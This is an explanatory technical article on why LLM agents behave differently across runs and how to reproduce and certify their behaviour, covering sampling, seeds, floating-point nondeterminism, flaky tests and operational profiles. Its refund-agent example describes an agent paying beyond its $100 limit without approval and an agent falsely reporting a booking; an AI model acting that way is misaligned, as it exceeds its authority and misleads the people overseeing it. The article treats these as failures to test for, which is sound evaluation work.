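# Reproducing and Certifying the Behaviour of LLM Agents Whose Actions Depend on Memory, Context and Time

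## Why running an agent twice gives different results

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes text as input and computes how probable each possible next piece of text is. An LLM agent is a program that repeatedly calls an LLM and turns its output into actions, such as querying a database, sending an email or making a payment. Companies use agents to answer customers, write software and search documents, and they test agents before trusting them with important work. The results are harder to interpret than those of ordinary software tests, because an agent can pass a test one day and fail it the next even though nobody has changed its code. Reproducing an agent's behaviour means making it occur again under stated conditions. Certifying it means declaring, based on tests, that the agent meets a requirement, such as never paying out more than its limit. Both require knowing why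 two attempts at the same task can give different results.

### From next-word probabilities to actions

A model works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the softmax formula turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, which the operator sets. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives an example in which a customer-support agent has four candidates for its next step: look up the order (score 2.5), escalate the case (1.35), ask the customer a question (1.0) or deny the request (−1.0). At T = 1 the exponentials are about 12.18, 3.86, 2.72 and 0.37. Dividing each by their sum, about 19.13, gives the middle row below. The last column is the chance that two independent draws disagree,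 which is one minus the sum of the squared probabilities.

| Temperature | Look up order | Escalate | Ask customer | Deny | Two draws differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.869 | 0.087 | 0.043 | 0.001 | 24% |
| 1.0 | 0.637 | 0.202 | 0.142 | 0.019 | 53% |
| 2.0 | 0.453 | 0.255 | 0.214 | 0.079 | 68% |

The scores are invented, and in a real model a name such as "escalate case" takes up several tokens, but the arithmetic is the same.

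A second component, the decoder, uses the probabilities to pick a token. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable one. Sampling gives each token a share of the interval from 0 to 1 equal to its probability, draws a number from that interval, and picks the token whose share contains it. At T = 1, the lookup's share is the first 0.637, so a draw of 0.41 selects the lookup, while a draw of 0.70 selects the escalation. The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, an algorithm whose output looks random but repeats the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. As the temperature falls towards zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding.

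The decoder then appends the chosen token to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the longer text. This repeats until the output is complete, so an early draw affects everything after it.

An agent puts a second loop around this one. The program around the model, called the scaffold or harness, builds a prompt, sends it to the model, reads an action from the reply, carries out the action through a tool (a function such as "look up order") and adds the result to the next prompt. In OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents*, the loop runs until it reaches an exit condition, such as an error, a maximum number of turns or a reply that contains no tool call. A run is one complete attempt at one task from a stated starting state. Its trajectory is the full ordered record of prompts, model outputs, tool calls and tool results. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*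 calls these the "trial" and the "transcript", and separates both from the outcome, which is the state of the world when the run ends. For example, an agent can write "Your flight has been booked" when the database holds no reservation.

Because an agent runs two nested loops, a difference of a few tokens can grow into a different course of action. A different draw that might only change the phrasing of a chatbot's reply may change which tool an agent's scaffold calls, and therefore what the tool returns and what every later prompt contains. *AgentCgroup* (2026), a study of the computing resources that coding agents use, reports running one programming task three times. The runs produced three different solutions, which followed different strategies and changed different numbers of files.

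### A refund agent

An online shop might use one LLM agent to triage incoming messages and another to settle refund requests. The triage agent sees each request first and hands the refund agent a short summary. The refund agent reads an order database and can issue payments. It keeps notes on customers between sessions so returning customers don't have to explain everything again. It may refund up to $100 on its own and needs a human supervisor's approval for anything above that.

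This setup is ordinary. OpenAI's guide has sample code in which a triage agent hands customers over to an order agent with a refund tool, and Anthropic sketches a test for a support agent that must verify the customer's identity, keep the refund to $100 or less and leave the ticket resolved. OpenAI also advises engineers to rate each tool's risk, using factors such as financial impact and reversibility, and to use the ratings to trigger a pause for checks. A shop that took this advice seriously would have the refund tool itself reject large payments without approval, so nothing the model wrote could break the limit. In the example, the limit exists only as an instruction in the prompt, so engineers need to test whether the agent follows it.

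Text that reaches the agent from other systems, such as the triage summary or a retrieved policy page, is its upstream context.

### One task on two days

Suppose a customer writes on a Monday that a $120 coffee grinder arrived broken and asks for a refund. The shop accepts returns for 30 days after delivery, and Monday is day 30. The triage agent passes on the summary "Grinder arrived broken, wants refund". The refund agent finds no notes on this customer. It looks up the order, sees the price, and gets the supervisor's approval. It then pays the refund and saves the note "Supervisor approved refund for this customer." The testers count the run as a pass and send the same message again on Tuesday.

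Monday's run changed the database. The order now has a refund on it, so the agent should refuse a second one, but if it does, it will fail a test that expects a payment. Tool results can also change for reasons unrelated to the test, such as a clerk correcting a price or a lookup timing out.

The testers restore the database and try again. Monday's note, left by an earlier, successful run, is still in the agent's memory, and the scaffold puts it into the prompt. A model could easily treat the note as standing permission and pay $120 without asking anyone, which is the failure the limit exists to prevent.

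They delete the note. But it is still Tuesday, day 31, and the return window has closed, so they set the agent's clock back to Monday. The triage agent's output varies between runs, like any other LLM agent's, and this time it summarises the same message as "Unhappy with grinder, wants money back". The summary no longer includes the word "broken", and the refund agent asks the customer a question it did not ask before.

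The testers save Monday's summary and feed in that exact text, but they do not control the model, because the shop rents access to it from a provider over the internet. *Belief-State Engine* (2026), a paper on planning with language models, lists silent model updates among the reasons commercial services do not guarantee identical outputs for identical inputs. To limit the effect, it ran any two methods it was comparing on the same day. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) illustrates what such an update could do to a support team whose agent routes 93% of tickets correctly on Monday. The provider replaces the model, and by Wednesday the figure is 71%, with no alert. These figures are illustrative and not tied to a named company, but providers do update models without notice.

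Results can differ even when the provider has also changed nothing, because the decoder draws fresh random numbers on each run. One draw may lead the agent to make a payment call instead of the call that requests approval. Setting the temperature to zero removes the draws but not all the variation, because tiny rounding differences on the provider's servers can reverse a near-tie between possible next words. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) gives a hypothetical example with "eggs" at 0.500 and "butter" at 0.499.

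### Random draws and starting state

These sources of difference fall into two groups, and a formula from Hydari and Iqbal makes the division clear. Slightly simplified, the model's output at one step is

Y = D(P(· | S), R)

where S is the state of the agent at that step (the user's goal, the conversation, memory, tools and environment), P is the model's probabilities for that state, D is the decoder and R is the current position of the random number generator. If two copies of the agent have the same S and the same R, and their hardware does the same arithmetic, they compute the same probabilities, make the same draw and pick the same token. Their texts are then still identical, so the argument repeats for the next token and for every token after it. A sampled output is perfectly repeatable under those conditions.

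Only the random draw varies in R. The starting state includes everything else that can affect a run: the model version, the scaffold, the environment, the memory, the incoming context and the date.

Random draws and differences in starting state call for different tests. If testers run the refund agent a hundred times from one starting state, the share of passes estimates the probability of a pass from that state, but not from others. Suppose the agent respects the limit in 98% of runs when its notes are empty and in 60% when they contain an old approval. Testers who only use empty notes will measure a pass rate of about 98%, however many runs they do. If half of the shop's customers have an old approval on file, the true pass rate in service is 79%. To find that out, testers have to control the notes and vary them deliberately.

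The opposite mistake is to let the starting state change between runs. The pass rate then combines results from several conditions in unknown proportions, so nobody can repeat the measurement.

| Source | Random draw or starting state | What a tester can do |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Random draw | Repeat the run; fix the seed where possible |
| Numerical variation | Behaves like a draw on a rented service | Repeat the run; control the servers, if they are one's own |
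| Tool results | Starting state, apart from chance events such as timeouts | Restore the database, or reuse recorded results |
| Upstream context | Starting state for the refund agent alone | Save the text and feed it in again |
| Memory | Starting state | Save and restore the notes; try several versions |
| Date | Starting state | Set the agent's clock |
| Hosted model | Starting state | Request a fixed version, if the provider offers one |

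The last column largely follows the controls that Hydari and Iqbal list. The entries in the middle column depend on what is being tested, so testers have to decide that before they can sort the causes. A new triage summary is a change of starting state if they test the refund agent alone, but if they test the two agents as one system, it is the result of a random draw inside that system, and repetition is the right treatment.

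An agent can behave differently from one run to the next even when it starts from the same state. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, gave six models from 2024 and 2025 19 tasks, ten times each, with the temperature at 1.0. The agents mostly called the same tools in the same order, but the details they passed to those tools, such as search terms and date formats, varied a good deal. The tools did not cause this variation, because they were simulated and always returned the same result for the same input. Most of the models ran on their providers' own services, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of sampling from those of numerical variation.

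### The comparison with flaky tests

Long before agents existed, software engineers had a similar problem with flaky tests, which can both pass and fail on unchanged code. *A Survey of Flaky Tests* (Parry, Kapfhammer and colleagues, 2022) describes one from the PySyft project that required a component with 10,000 data points to load in under one second. The test could fail on a slow machine even if the code had no bug, and the developers eventually removed it. One common kind of flaky test is the order-dependent test, whose result depends on which tests ran before it.

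Flaky tests are common and expensive. In *A Study on the Lifecycle of Flaky Tests*, Lam, Muşlu and colleagues cite a report from Google that almost 16% of the company's 4.2 million individual tests fail independently of changes to code or tests. They also describe how Microsoft's build system reruns a failed test once. If the test then passes, the system marks it as flaky, files a bug report and lets the build continue.

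Much of this carries over to agents. The note left behind by Monday's run makes Tuesday's test order-dependent in the usual sense. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) draws the analogy directly and notes that here too, developers may be unable to tell whether a failed test reflects a real defect, an unlucky sample, a condition in the environment or some mixture of these. *Systemic Flakiness* (Parry and Kapfhammer, 2025) studied 810 flaky tests and found that 75% belonged to clusters that tended to fail together, mostly because of network trouble and unstable external services. If the order database goes down for a minute, twenty of the refund agent's tests may fail at once, and it would be wrong to count those as twenty separate pieces of evidence against the agent.

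The analogy with flaky tests is weaker when it comes to retries. t0yv0 (2025), in *evals are not flaky tests*, accepts retries when a team is confident that its own software is deterministic and only some outside service is unreliable, because the team isn't testing that service. An agent's randomness is part of what is being tested, and retries hide it. If a test allows three attempts and requires only one success, an agent that succeeds 90% of the time passes in 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9% of cases. If a bad prompt change cuts its success rate to 50%, it still passes in 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5% of cases, and the team will probably ship the change. This rule is plainly wrong for the refund limit, where even one overpayment is a failure.

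Researchers disagree about whether variation is a fault. Bhardwaj argues that engineers treat flakiness in ordinary software as a defect to eliminate, whereas in agents non-determinism is a "feature" that tests must accommodate. *Stochastic CHAOS* goes further and argues against deterministic inference altogether. These views have some merit, because an operator who sets the temperature above zero has asked for variation, and greedy decoding can produce repetitive text.

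By contrast, *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) keeps the older ideal of repeatable tests. It replaces the model during tests with a mock, a stand-in that returns prepared replies, so that ordinary pass-or-fail checks work again. Ordinary software never fully met that ideal either. According to Lam and colleagues, Harman and O'Hearn at Facebook proposed that engineers assume all tests are flaky.

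The two camps are partly talking about different parts of the agent. The code that parses the model's reply and records a refund is ordinary software, and a mock is a good way to test it. The wording of an apology can vary freely. The hard cases are choices such as whether to ask before paying $120, which come from the same random sampling as the apology but which the shop wants to go the same way every time. Yagubyan found a similar split: variation in which tools the agent called was linked to failure, while variation in the details passed to them had no detectable link. A mock can't test the $120 decision, because the tester has already written the model's answer into it.

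## Stating what the test is meant to show

The shop wants to know whether its refund agent asks before paying $120, but that question is too vague for any set of runs to settle. If the agent fails to ask once in ten thousand requests, one engineer may call that a pass and another a failure. A testable claim names the agent's version, the requests it covers, what counts as a failure and how many failures are too many. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives an example for an LLM service that answers billing questions. The operator accepts a version only if tests show, with 95% confidence, that serious failures occur in fewer than 2.5% (an illustrative threshold) of billing-dispute conversations with its own customers. Serious failures include materially wrong advice, leaks of private account data and false reports that a dispute is resolved.

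### Three claims

The shop might want to make any of these claims about its agent:

- Reproducibility: engineers can make this recorded run happen again.
- Fixed state: from this starting state, the agent fails in fewer than 1% of runs.
- In use: over the starting states it meets in service, the agent fails in fewer than 1% of runs.

To claim that a run is reproducible, testers need a record of it and a second run that matches, so they first have to decide what counts as a match. *Replayable Financial Agents* (Khatchadourian, 2026) presents the Determinism-Faithfulness Assurance Harness (DFAH), a protocol for rerunning agents that use tools. It lets testers compare final decisions, the set of tools called, the order of the calls, the inputs passed to the tools or the results returned. When Claude Sonnet 4 handled 50 invented data-quality problems three times each, all three decisions agreed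 in 84% of cases, but the order of the tool calls agreed in only 26%. In one case all three runs decided to quarantine a faulty record, but only the first also called the tool that escalates to a human.

A reproduced run is a single sample of the agent's behaviour, so it can't show how often the agent fails. If the agent fails 8% of the time from some state, most recorded runs from that state are successes, and an engineer can reproduce one of them a thousand times without seeing a failure. The reproduced behaviour may also be wrong, since an agent can give the same wrong answer every time.

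A fixed-state claim therefore needs many runs from the same restored state, each with fresh random draws. These runs provide little evidence about other states. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) make the same point about tasks outside a benchmark in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*.

In *More Agents, More Reliable?*, Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026) had three models read hazard statements from saved web pages on nine chemicals, ten times per chemical. The best model did not fail in any of its 90 calls. When they treated every call as separate evidence, their estimates of its failure rate ran from 0.05% to 3.6%, depending on prior assumptions. When they counted each chemical once, the upper end rose to 33.5%, because they had nine observations instead of 90.

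An in-use claim requires runs from many states and evidence of how often each state occurs. The shop has to get those frequencies from its own business records, because test runs can't supply them.

### Average or worst state

Let p(s) be the probability that a run fails when it starts from state s, which includes the customer's request. In deterministic software p(s) is always 0 or 1, but for an agent it can be anything in between.

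The shop can certify the average of p(s) over a stated mix of states, where w(s) is the share of tasks that start from s:

average = Σ_s w(s) · p(s)

Or it can certify the worst value over a stated list of states L:

worst = max p(s), for s in L

Suppose the shop has improved the agent since the earlier tests. With clean notes it now overpays, meaning that it pays more than $100 without approval, in 0.1% of runs. With a stale approval in its notes, like the one Monday's run left behind, it overpays in 8%. If 5% of tasks meet a stale approval, the average is

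0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 8% = 0.095% + 0.4% = 0.495%

The agent's average overpayment rate is within the 1% limit, but its rate in the worst state, when it has a stale note, is eight times that limit. In 10,000 tasks it would overpay about 50 times, about 40 of them in the 500 tasks with a stale note.

The average is the right figure for a shop that knows its customers well and cares only about its total losses. It is a poor guide when people can choose the state. Zhao notes that attackers choose their inputs in response to a system's defences, so their success rate may differ from the rate in ordinary use. A customer who discovers that one approval makes later refunds easier can keep coming back. If each attempt has an 8% chance of producing an overpayment, ten independent attempts have a 57% chance of producing at least one.

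Worst-state certification also holds for any mix of the listed states. A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, so if every state is below 1%, the average is too. However, each state needs enough runs of its own, and one state that customers almost never encounter can block a release. The result doesn't cover states that nobody thought to list.

A shop can require both, for example an average below 1% and no listed state above 2%. The refund agent would fail that test, and the sensible response would be to fix how it handles old approvals.

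### Choosing the mix of states

The average is accurate only if stale approvals turn up in 5% of tasks. If they turned up in 20%, the same agent would overpay in 1.68% of all tasks. Its overpayment rate would cross the 1% limit when the share of tasks with stale approvals reached about 11.4%.

Reliability engineers call a mix of this kind an operational profile. Musa's *Operational profiles in software-reliability engineering* (1993) sets out a systematic way to develop one and use it to guide development and testing. *The Operational Profile* (1996) traces the concept to a 1987 book by Musa, Iannino and Okumoto. Musa's *More Reliable Software Faster and Cheaper*, published by StickyMinds, defines the profile as a complete set of a system's operations with their probabilities of occurrence. In its example of a call-forwarding product, processing a fax call received 17% of the 500 test cases,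 or 85. Usage figures can come from an earlier release, field data or the product's business case, or from estimates if none of these is available. Musa argues that an inaccurate profile is far better than none. That is reasonable advice for allocating test effort, but in the refund example an error of a few percentage points could decide whether the agent passes.

For an agent, a list of operations isn't detailed enough. "Refund request" covers both cases with clean notes and cases with stale approvals, and their failure rates differ by a factor of 80. Tunctürk and colleagues advise splitting requests into groups of similar difficulty, using features such as the type of task and the evidence available. But their own groups depended on how many hazard statements a chemical had, which was part of the answer, so nobody could have used them to sort a log of incoming requests. The shop has the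 same problem if it doesn't log which notes the agent had in its context.

A prompt's wording can also affect the result. Zhao cites an experiment by Sclar and colleagues in which changing a prompt's format but not its meaning shifted the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a 2023 model, by up to 76 percentage points. Testers should therefore use messages from real customers instead of reusing one tidy sentence.

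A short log leaves the mix of requests uncertain. If m of M logged requests belong to a group, Tunctürk and colleagues put the group's expected share between m/(M + c) and (m + c)/(M + c), where c is the weight given to prior assumptions. With c = 2, a log of 40 requests that includes two stale approvals gives a range of 4.8% to 9.5%, and the agent passes at both ends. But this range doesn't account for sampling error. If the true share were 12%, enough to put the agent over the limit, about one in eight logs of this size would still contain two or fewer stale approvals.

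Testers can run the states out of proportion to their use if they weight the results to match it. For example, they can do 500 runs with a stale approval and 500 without, then weight the two failure rates by 0.05 and 0.95. This gives a much better estimate for the worst state than a proportional sample of 1,000 runs, which would include only 50 with a stale approval. As Zhao points out, weighting can't make up for a state that has no runs.

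Without such weights, a collection of deliberately difficult cases finds faults but doesn't measure how often customers will meet them. Zhao illustrates this with Adams's 1984 study of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults each caused a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Removing a hundred of those faults prevents 0.02 failures a year, a tenth of the 0.2 prevented by removing a single fault that appears every five years.

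Use in deployment can differ from the operational profile assumed in testing. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990), from Bell Labs, attributes the gap between a system's expected reliability and its reliability in beta testing to such a difference. Wohlin, in *Re-Certification of Software Reliability without Re-Testing*, explains why reliability is usually worse than expected when use changes. Engineers test most thoroughly the parts they expect to be used most, so a shift in use is a shift towards parts with more undiscovered faults. A team that tunes its agent's prompts against the common cases can expect a similar drop in reliability when use shifts.

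The refund agent can change its own profile. Each approved refund may leave another note, so the share of tasks with a stale approval can rise above 11.4% even if the customers, the model and every p(s) stay the same.

Wohlin proposed recalculating reliability for the new pattern of use, from estimates of the faults remaining in each part, and retesting only if the result was too low. Testers who have kept a separate failure rate for each state can recalculate reliability with one line of arithmetic, and need new runs only for states they haven't tested.

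There is little evidence so far on how well operational profiles work for LLMs. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) applied them to language models but had no real usage data, so it simulated the profiles from benchmarks. Tunctürk and colleagues simply declared theirs, at 20% and 80%. Zhao lists whether such profiles predict failures in service as a question that future work must answer.

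### What counts as a failure

Testers can look for failure in the final state, in the agent's actions or in its exact text. A final-state check for the refund agent is a short script that searches the database for payments over $100 with no approval attached. It accepts any wording and any sequence of actions that leads to a valid final state. It would miss an agent that read another customer's records, because reading leaves the database unchanged. Huo and colleagues point out that many agent failures are visible only in the trajectory, and they recommend basing acceptance criteria on trajectories, or on results over many runs, instead of on a single output.

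A rule against forbidden actions has to distinguish attempts from effects. In an experiment in *AgentEval* (Gao, 2026), an agent tried to resolve a support ticket under the wrong identity. The system rejected the attempt, nothing changed, and the agent then resolved the ticket correctly. Gao's checks passed the run because the rule concerned what happened to the ticket. A tester measuring how often the agent attempts forbidden actions would have counted a failure. In the shop's current setup the distinction hardly matters, because the payment tool carries out whatever the agent requests. If the shop moved the $100 limit into the tool, an attempt to overpay would no longer result in an overpayment, and the tester would have to specify which of the two the claim covers.

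Requiring exact text makes sense for a legal notice that customers must receive word for word, or for checking a reproducibility claim, but it would fail good runs when the agent is writing an apology.

The failure rate also depends on the scope of the task. Gao checked 192 runs of a simulated retail agent. The agent failed in 5 runs (2.6%) when judged only on whether it completed the product return, and in 15 (7.8%) when judged on the customer's whole request. In one run, it returned a thermostat correctly but did not make the requested change to a separate order for a mouse.

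A useless agent can also pass a test that defines failure too narrowly. An agent that passes every request to a human never overpays, so the shop needs a second claim about how many refunds the agent completes. Zhao proposes that testers decide in advance how to score a conversation that ends in escalation, abandonment or a turn limit.

Testers should also decide how to treat missing evidence. When Gao hid the necessary records from a simple checker, the checker marked all 192 runs as failures, although the agent's behaviour had not changed. A second checker, which first tested whether the records were complete, marked all the runs "unknown". Testers can then report a range by counting the unknown runs first as failures and then as successes.

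### Graders that change their minds

A database query returns the same verdict every time. But some questions, such as whether the agent gave the customer an honest explanation, need a person or another LLM as the grader, and an LLM grader's verdicts can vary for the same reasons as the agent's behaviour.

Researchers isolate this variation by grading the same outputs repeatedly. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the comparison with the same model version and instructions at temperature zero. The total score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed on 21.2% of prompts. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged 50 pairs of answers ten times each at temperature zero and gave the same verdict all ten times on 80% of them. These judges had to pick the better of two answers, which is often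 a close call, so a yes-or-no question about a refund should produce fewer reversals.

A claim about rare failures depends on only a few verdicts, so it can be unreliable even when the totals are stable. If 5 runs in 1,000 fail, changing five other verdicts from pass to fail doubles the measured rate.

Consistent errors are worse. Suppose a grader misses a share a of real failures and wrongly fails a share b of good runs. The measured failure rate is then

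measured = p · (1 − a) + (1 − p) · b

For the refund agent with clean notes, p is 0.1%. A grader that misses 10% of real failures and wrongly fails 1% of good runs gives a measured rate of 1.09%, almost all of it false alarms. The agent then fails a 1% limit even though its true rate is well below it, and more runs won't correct the error. The error can also go the other way. A grader that misses half of all failures makes a true rate of 1.5% look like 0.75%.

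Grading each run several times and taking the majority verdict reduces random reversals but doesn't remove consistent errors. Agreement between different graders doesn't prove that they are right either, because they may share a bias. Graders also often disagree. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found 86% agreement when one LLM judge repeated its work and 76% between different judges. Zhao proposes having experts audit a sample of the verdicts and carrying the grader's error rates into the final estimate. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) recommends planting known violations and measuring how often the judge accepts the agent's own errors. For the refund limit, the shop can avoid the problem by using the database query instead of a grader.

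### The test specification

All of these choices belong in a written specification that another team could follow. Khatchadourian's list is a good start, covering the case, the model, the prompt, the tool definitions, the parser that reads the model's reply, the stopping rule, the state of the environment and the sampling settings. The specification must cover more if the agent has memory and upstream context, or if the test is meant to support a claim about failure rates.

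| Field | Entry for the refund agent | Fix or record |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Overpays in under 1% of runs on average, and under 2% in each listed state | Fix |
| Requests | Saved messages from real customers | Fix |
| Model | Version requested, and version named in each reply | Fix the request, record the reply |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, and seed if the provider accepts one | Fix, and record what was sent |
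| Scaffold | Version of the prompt, parser and stopping rule | Fix |
| Tools | Definitions, and whether results are live or recorded | Fix; record every result |
| Environment | Copy of the order database; clock setting | Fix |
| Memory | One set of clean notes, one with a stale approval | Fix |
| Upstream context | Saved triage summaries | Fix |
| Mix of states | 95% clean, 5% stale, with the dates of the log | Fix |
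| Failure and grader | Payment over $100 without approval; version of the query | Fix |
| Missing evidence | How to count timeouts and incomplete records | Fix |
| Pass rule | Number of runs and confidence level | Fix before testing |
| Validity | Review date, and changes that require a new test | Fix |

Small omissions here can mislead. In Khatchadourian's experiments, when the parser found no valid decision in the reply, the program filled in the last option on the list, which was "investigate" in one task and "quarantine" in the other. The logs didn't mark these cases, so some of the agreement between runs may have come from the parser rather than the model. The logs also listed the temperature for the Claude models as zero, but the program never sent that setting, so those runs used the provider's default.

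## Controlling seeds, temperature and numerical variation

The refund agent's test specification has a row for sampling settings, where testers record the temperature and the seed. Those two settings make a model repeatable only if the server also computes exactly the same probabilities every time. Ordinary servers don't, so the settings alone don't provide the repeatability many engineers expect. Some hosted models no longer accept a custom temperature.

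### What a seed fixes

A seed fixes the random numbers that the decoder uses, but not the probabilities it applies them to. In the four-action example at temperature 1, a seed whose first draw is 0.70 makes the agent escalate every time. If an engineer edits the prompt and the lookup's probability rises to 0.75, the same seed produces a lookup. The two outputs differ from then on, so the remaining draws apply to different choices.

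The same prompt and seed can produce different outputs. In *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch*, Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2025) sampled from several models with fixed seeds and settings, changing only the number of GPUs (the processors that run the model) and the number of requests processed together. Across 12 such configurations, Qwen3-8B gave an average of 12 different outputs per problem on a mathematics benchmark, one for each configuration.

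Shared servers add a complication. If a server takes the random numbers for all its current requests from one generator, the numbers that a request receives can depend on who else is using the server. SGLang, an open-source program for running models, has a sampler that avoids this, which Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-42*, describe. It computes repeatable noise from the seed, adds the noise to each token's score, and picks the token with the highest total:

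chosen token = the i with the largest z_i / T + g_i, where g_i = −ln(−ln u_i)

Here u_i is a pseudo-random number between 0 and 1. Noise of this form, called Gumbel noise, selects each token with exactly its softmax probability. The same seed gives the same choice as long as the scores are the same.

Setting the temperature to 0 makes the seed irrelevant, but it also changes how the agent behaves. The agent in the four-action example looks up the order in 64% of runs at temperature 1 and in every run at temperature 0. If the shop's live agent runs at temperature 1, tests at temperature 0 will never show what it does in the other 36% of runs.

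### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most fractional numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits, and they round after every addition. With three significant digits, the same three numbers can have two different sums:

(1000 + 4) + 4 = 1000 + 4 = 1000

1000 + (4 + 4) = 1000 + 8 = 1010

In the first line, the computer rounds 1004 down to 1000 twice. In the second, it rounds 1008 up to 1010. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, gives a more extreme example. Eight numbers whose exact sum is zero produced 102 different totals when a program added them in 10,000 random orders.

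A language model adds up thousands of products to compute a single intermediate value, often in a 16-bit format called BF16. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, show that BF16 is so coarse that it stores 1.00012 as 1.0. The 32-bit format FP32 stores the same number with an error of about 0.00000004.

### From server load to a different action

Rounding alone wouldn't make results vary if the server always added in the same order. The order changes through a chain that starts with other people's requests:

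1. A server processes requests that arrive at about the same time as one batch, because this is much faster than handling them singly. The shop's request might share a batch with three others at night and sixty at noon.
2. The batch size affects the order of addition. In a large batch there are enough separate sums to occupy all the GPU's cores, so each core can add up a whole sum by itself. In a small batch some cores would sit idle, so the GPU's programs, called kernels, often split each sum between several cores and then combine the parts.
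3. A different order means different rounding, so the scores of the possible next tokens shift slightly.
4. If two tokens nearly tie, the shift can swap them. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, one configuration gave "know" 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Greedy decoding picks a different word in each.
5. The rest of the output can then change too. Gond and colleagues ran 350 requests one at a time and then again under load. The two outputs typically agreed for hundreds of tokens, but after the first difference most had almost no further matching stretch.
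6. In an agent, the tied tokens may begin the names of two tools. The refund agent might call the payment tool on a busy afternoon and the approval tool at night.

Yuan and colleagues attribute the variation partly to parallel threads that run in an unpredictable order. Thinking Machines disputes this common explanation. The kernels that run a trained model rarely add numbers in the order that threads finish, and multiplying the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU gave identical results each time. A server that received exactly the same set of requests would therefore repeat its output, but a customer sees variation because other customers' requests change.

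An agent at temperature zero may resolve a near-tie between two tokens the same way every time on a quiet test server, then the other way whenever the live server is busy. Repeating the test on the quiet server won't reveal this, so testers need to run the agent under realistic load.

Thinking Machines measured the effect by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open-weight model, at temperature zero. Each response was 1,000 tokens long. The model produced 80 different outputs, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" as Feynman's birthplace and eight with "New York City". After the company replaced the kernels with ones whose results don't depend on batch size, all 1,000 responses were the same.

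Near-ties are rare at any one token, but long outputs have many tokens. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, examined 2.6 million token choices by three small models. In about 1% of them the top two scores were within 0.1 of each other, which for two tokens alone means a split of 52.5% to 47.5% or closer. Switching to another type of GPU changed the gap between the two scores by a median of 0.063 in BF16. The team's model of the process estimates the chance p that a token flips as half the chance that the gap is smaller than the change, since only a change in one direction can reverse the order. Over L tokens, the chance of at least one flip is

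1 − (1 − p)^L

For small x, the share of choices with a gap below x was roughly 0.06x to 0.17x, depending on the model. Taking 0.1x, and using the median change for simplicity, p is about 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.063 = 0.00315. An output of 1,000 tokens then has a 96% chance of diverging, and an agent's run can be much longer. The measurements were consistent with this estimate. Between 31% and 100% of problems, depending on the model and benchmark, gave different outputs on different types of GPU. Differences between batches on a single GPU had less effect, changing 6% to 25% of outputs in ten of the twelve tests and none in the other two.

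### Making the computation repeatable

*Batch-invariant kernels* add the numbers for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines divides the work in the same way for all batch sizes, even where another way would be faster. Attention, the step in which the model combines information from earlier tokens, is harder because a long text may need several cores. An ordinary kernel might divide 1,000 stored tokens into four pieces of 250 or two pieces of 500, depending on how many cores are free. The batch-invariant version always uses pieces of 256, with the remaining 232 tokens in a final piece, so the order depends only on the text.

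Measurements of the slowdown from deterministic inference vary. Thinking Machines found its deterministic matrix multiplication about 20% slower than NVIDIA's standard library, while Gond and colleagues measured a slowdown of 63% at peak on their own GPU. In Thinking Machines' full test with Qwen3-8B on one GPU, generating 1,000 short outputs took 26 seconds normally, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version, and 42 seconds with a better attention kernel. SGLang now has a deterministic mode based on the same idea, but it slows every request in the batch. When one request in a batch of eleven needed repeatable output, Gond and colleagues found that the server's total speed fell from 931 to 415 tokens a second.

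The LLM-42 system makes output repeatable only for selected requests. The server generates a few dozen tokens normally, then checks them by running the model over them again in a pass of fixed size, so that numbers are added in the same order every time. It releases the tokens up to the first mismatch, replaces the mismatched token, discards the rest, and continues generating from the corrected text. Checking is fast because a model can process many known tokens in parallel but must generate new ones one at a time. In one test, over half of the requests never needed a correction.

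Neither approach alone is enough when the number of GPUs changes. Operators often divide a large model among several GPUs, each of which computes part of a sum. Two GPUs group the numbers differently from eight, which can change the rounding. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, batch-invariant kernels only reduced the number of distinct outputs across 12 configurations to between seven and eight. Their solution is to add numbers in a fixed tree order, so that four numbers are always added as (a + b) + (c + d). One GPU can do all three additions, or two GPUs can each do one bracket and then combine the results, with the same rounding. In the experiment, every configuration gave the same output when tree-based and batch-invariant kernels were used together.

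Higher precision makes rounding errors so small that they seldom reverse a near-tie. Yuan and colleagues compared 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size on a benchmark of mathematics problems. For one 7-billion-parameter model, over 90% of the outputs diverged in BF16 and 2.2% in FP32. Yuan and colleagues also built LayerCast, which saves memory by storing most of the model in 16 bits and converting each part to 32 bits just before use. Cooper and colleagues found that shrinking the rounding error tenfold makes these reversals about ten times rarer, but no level of precision rules them out completely.

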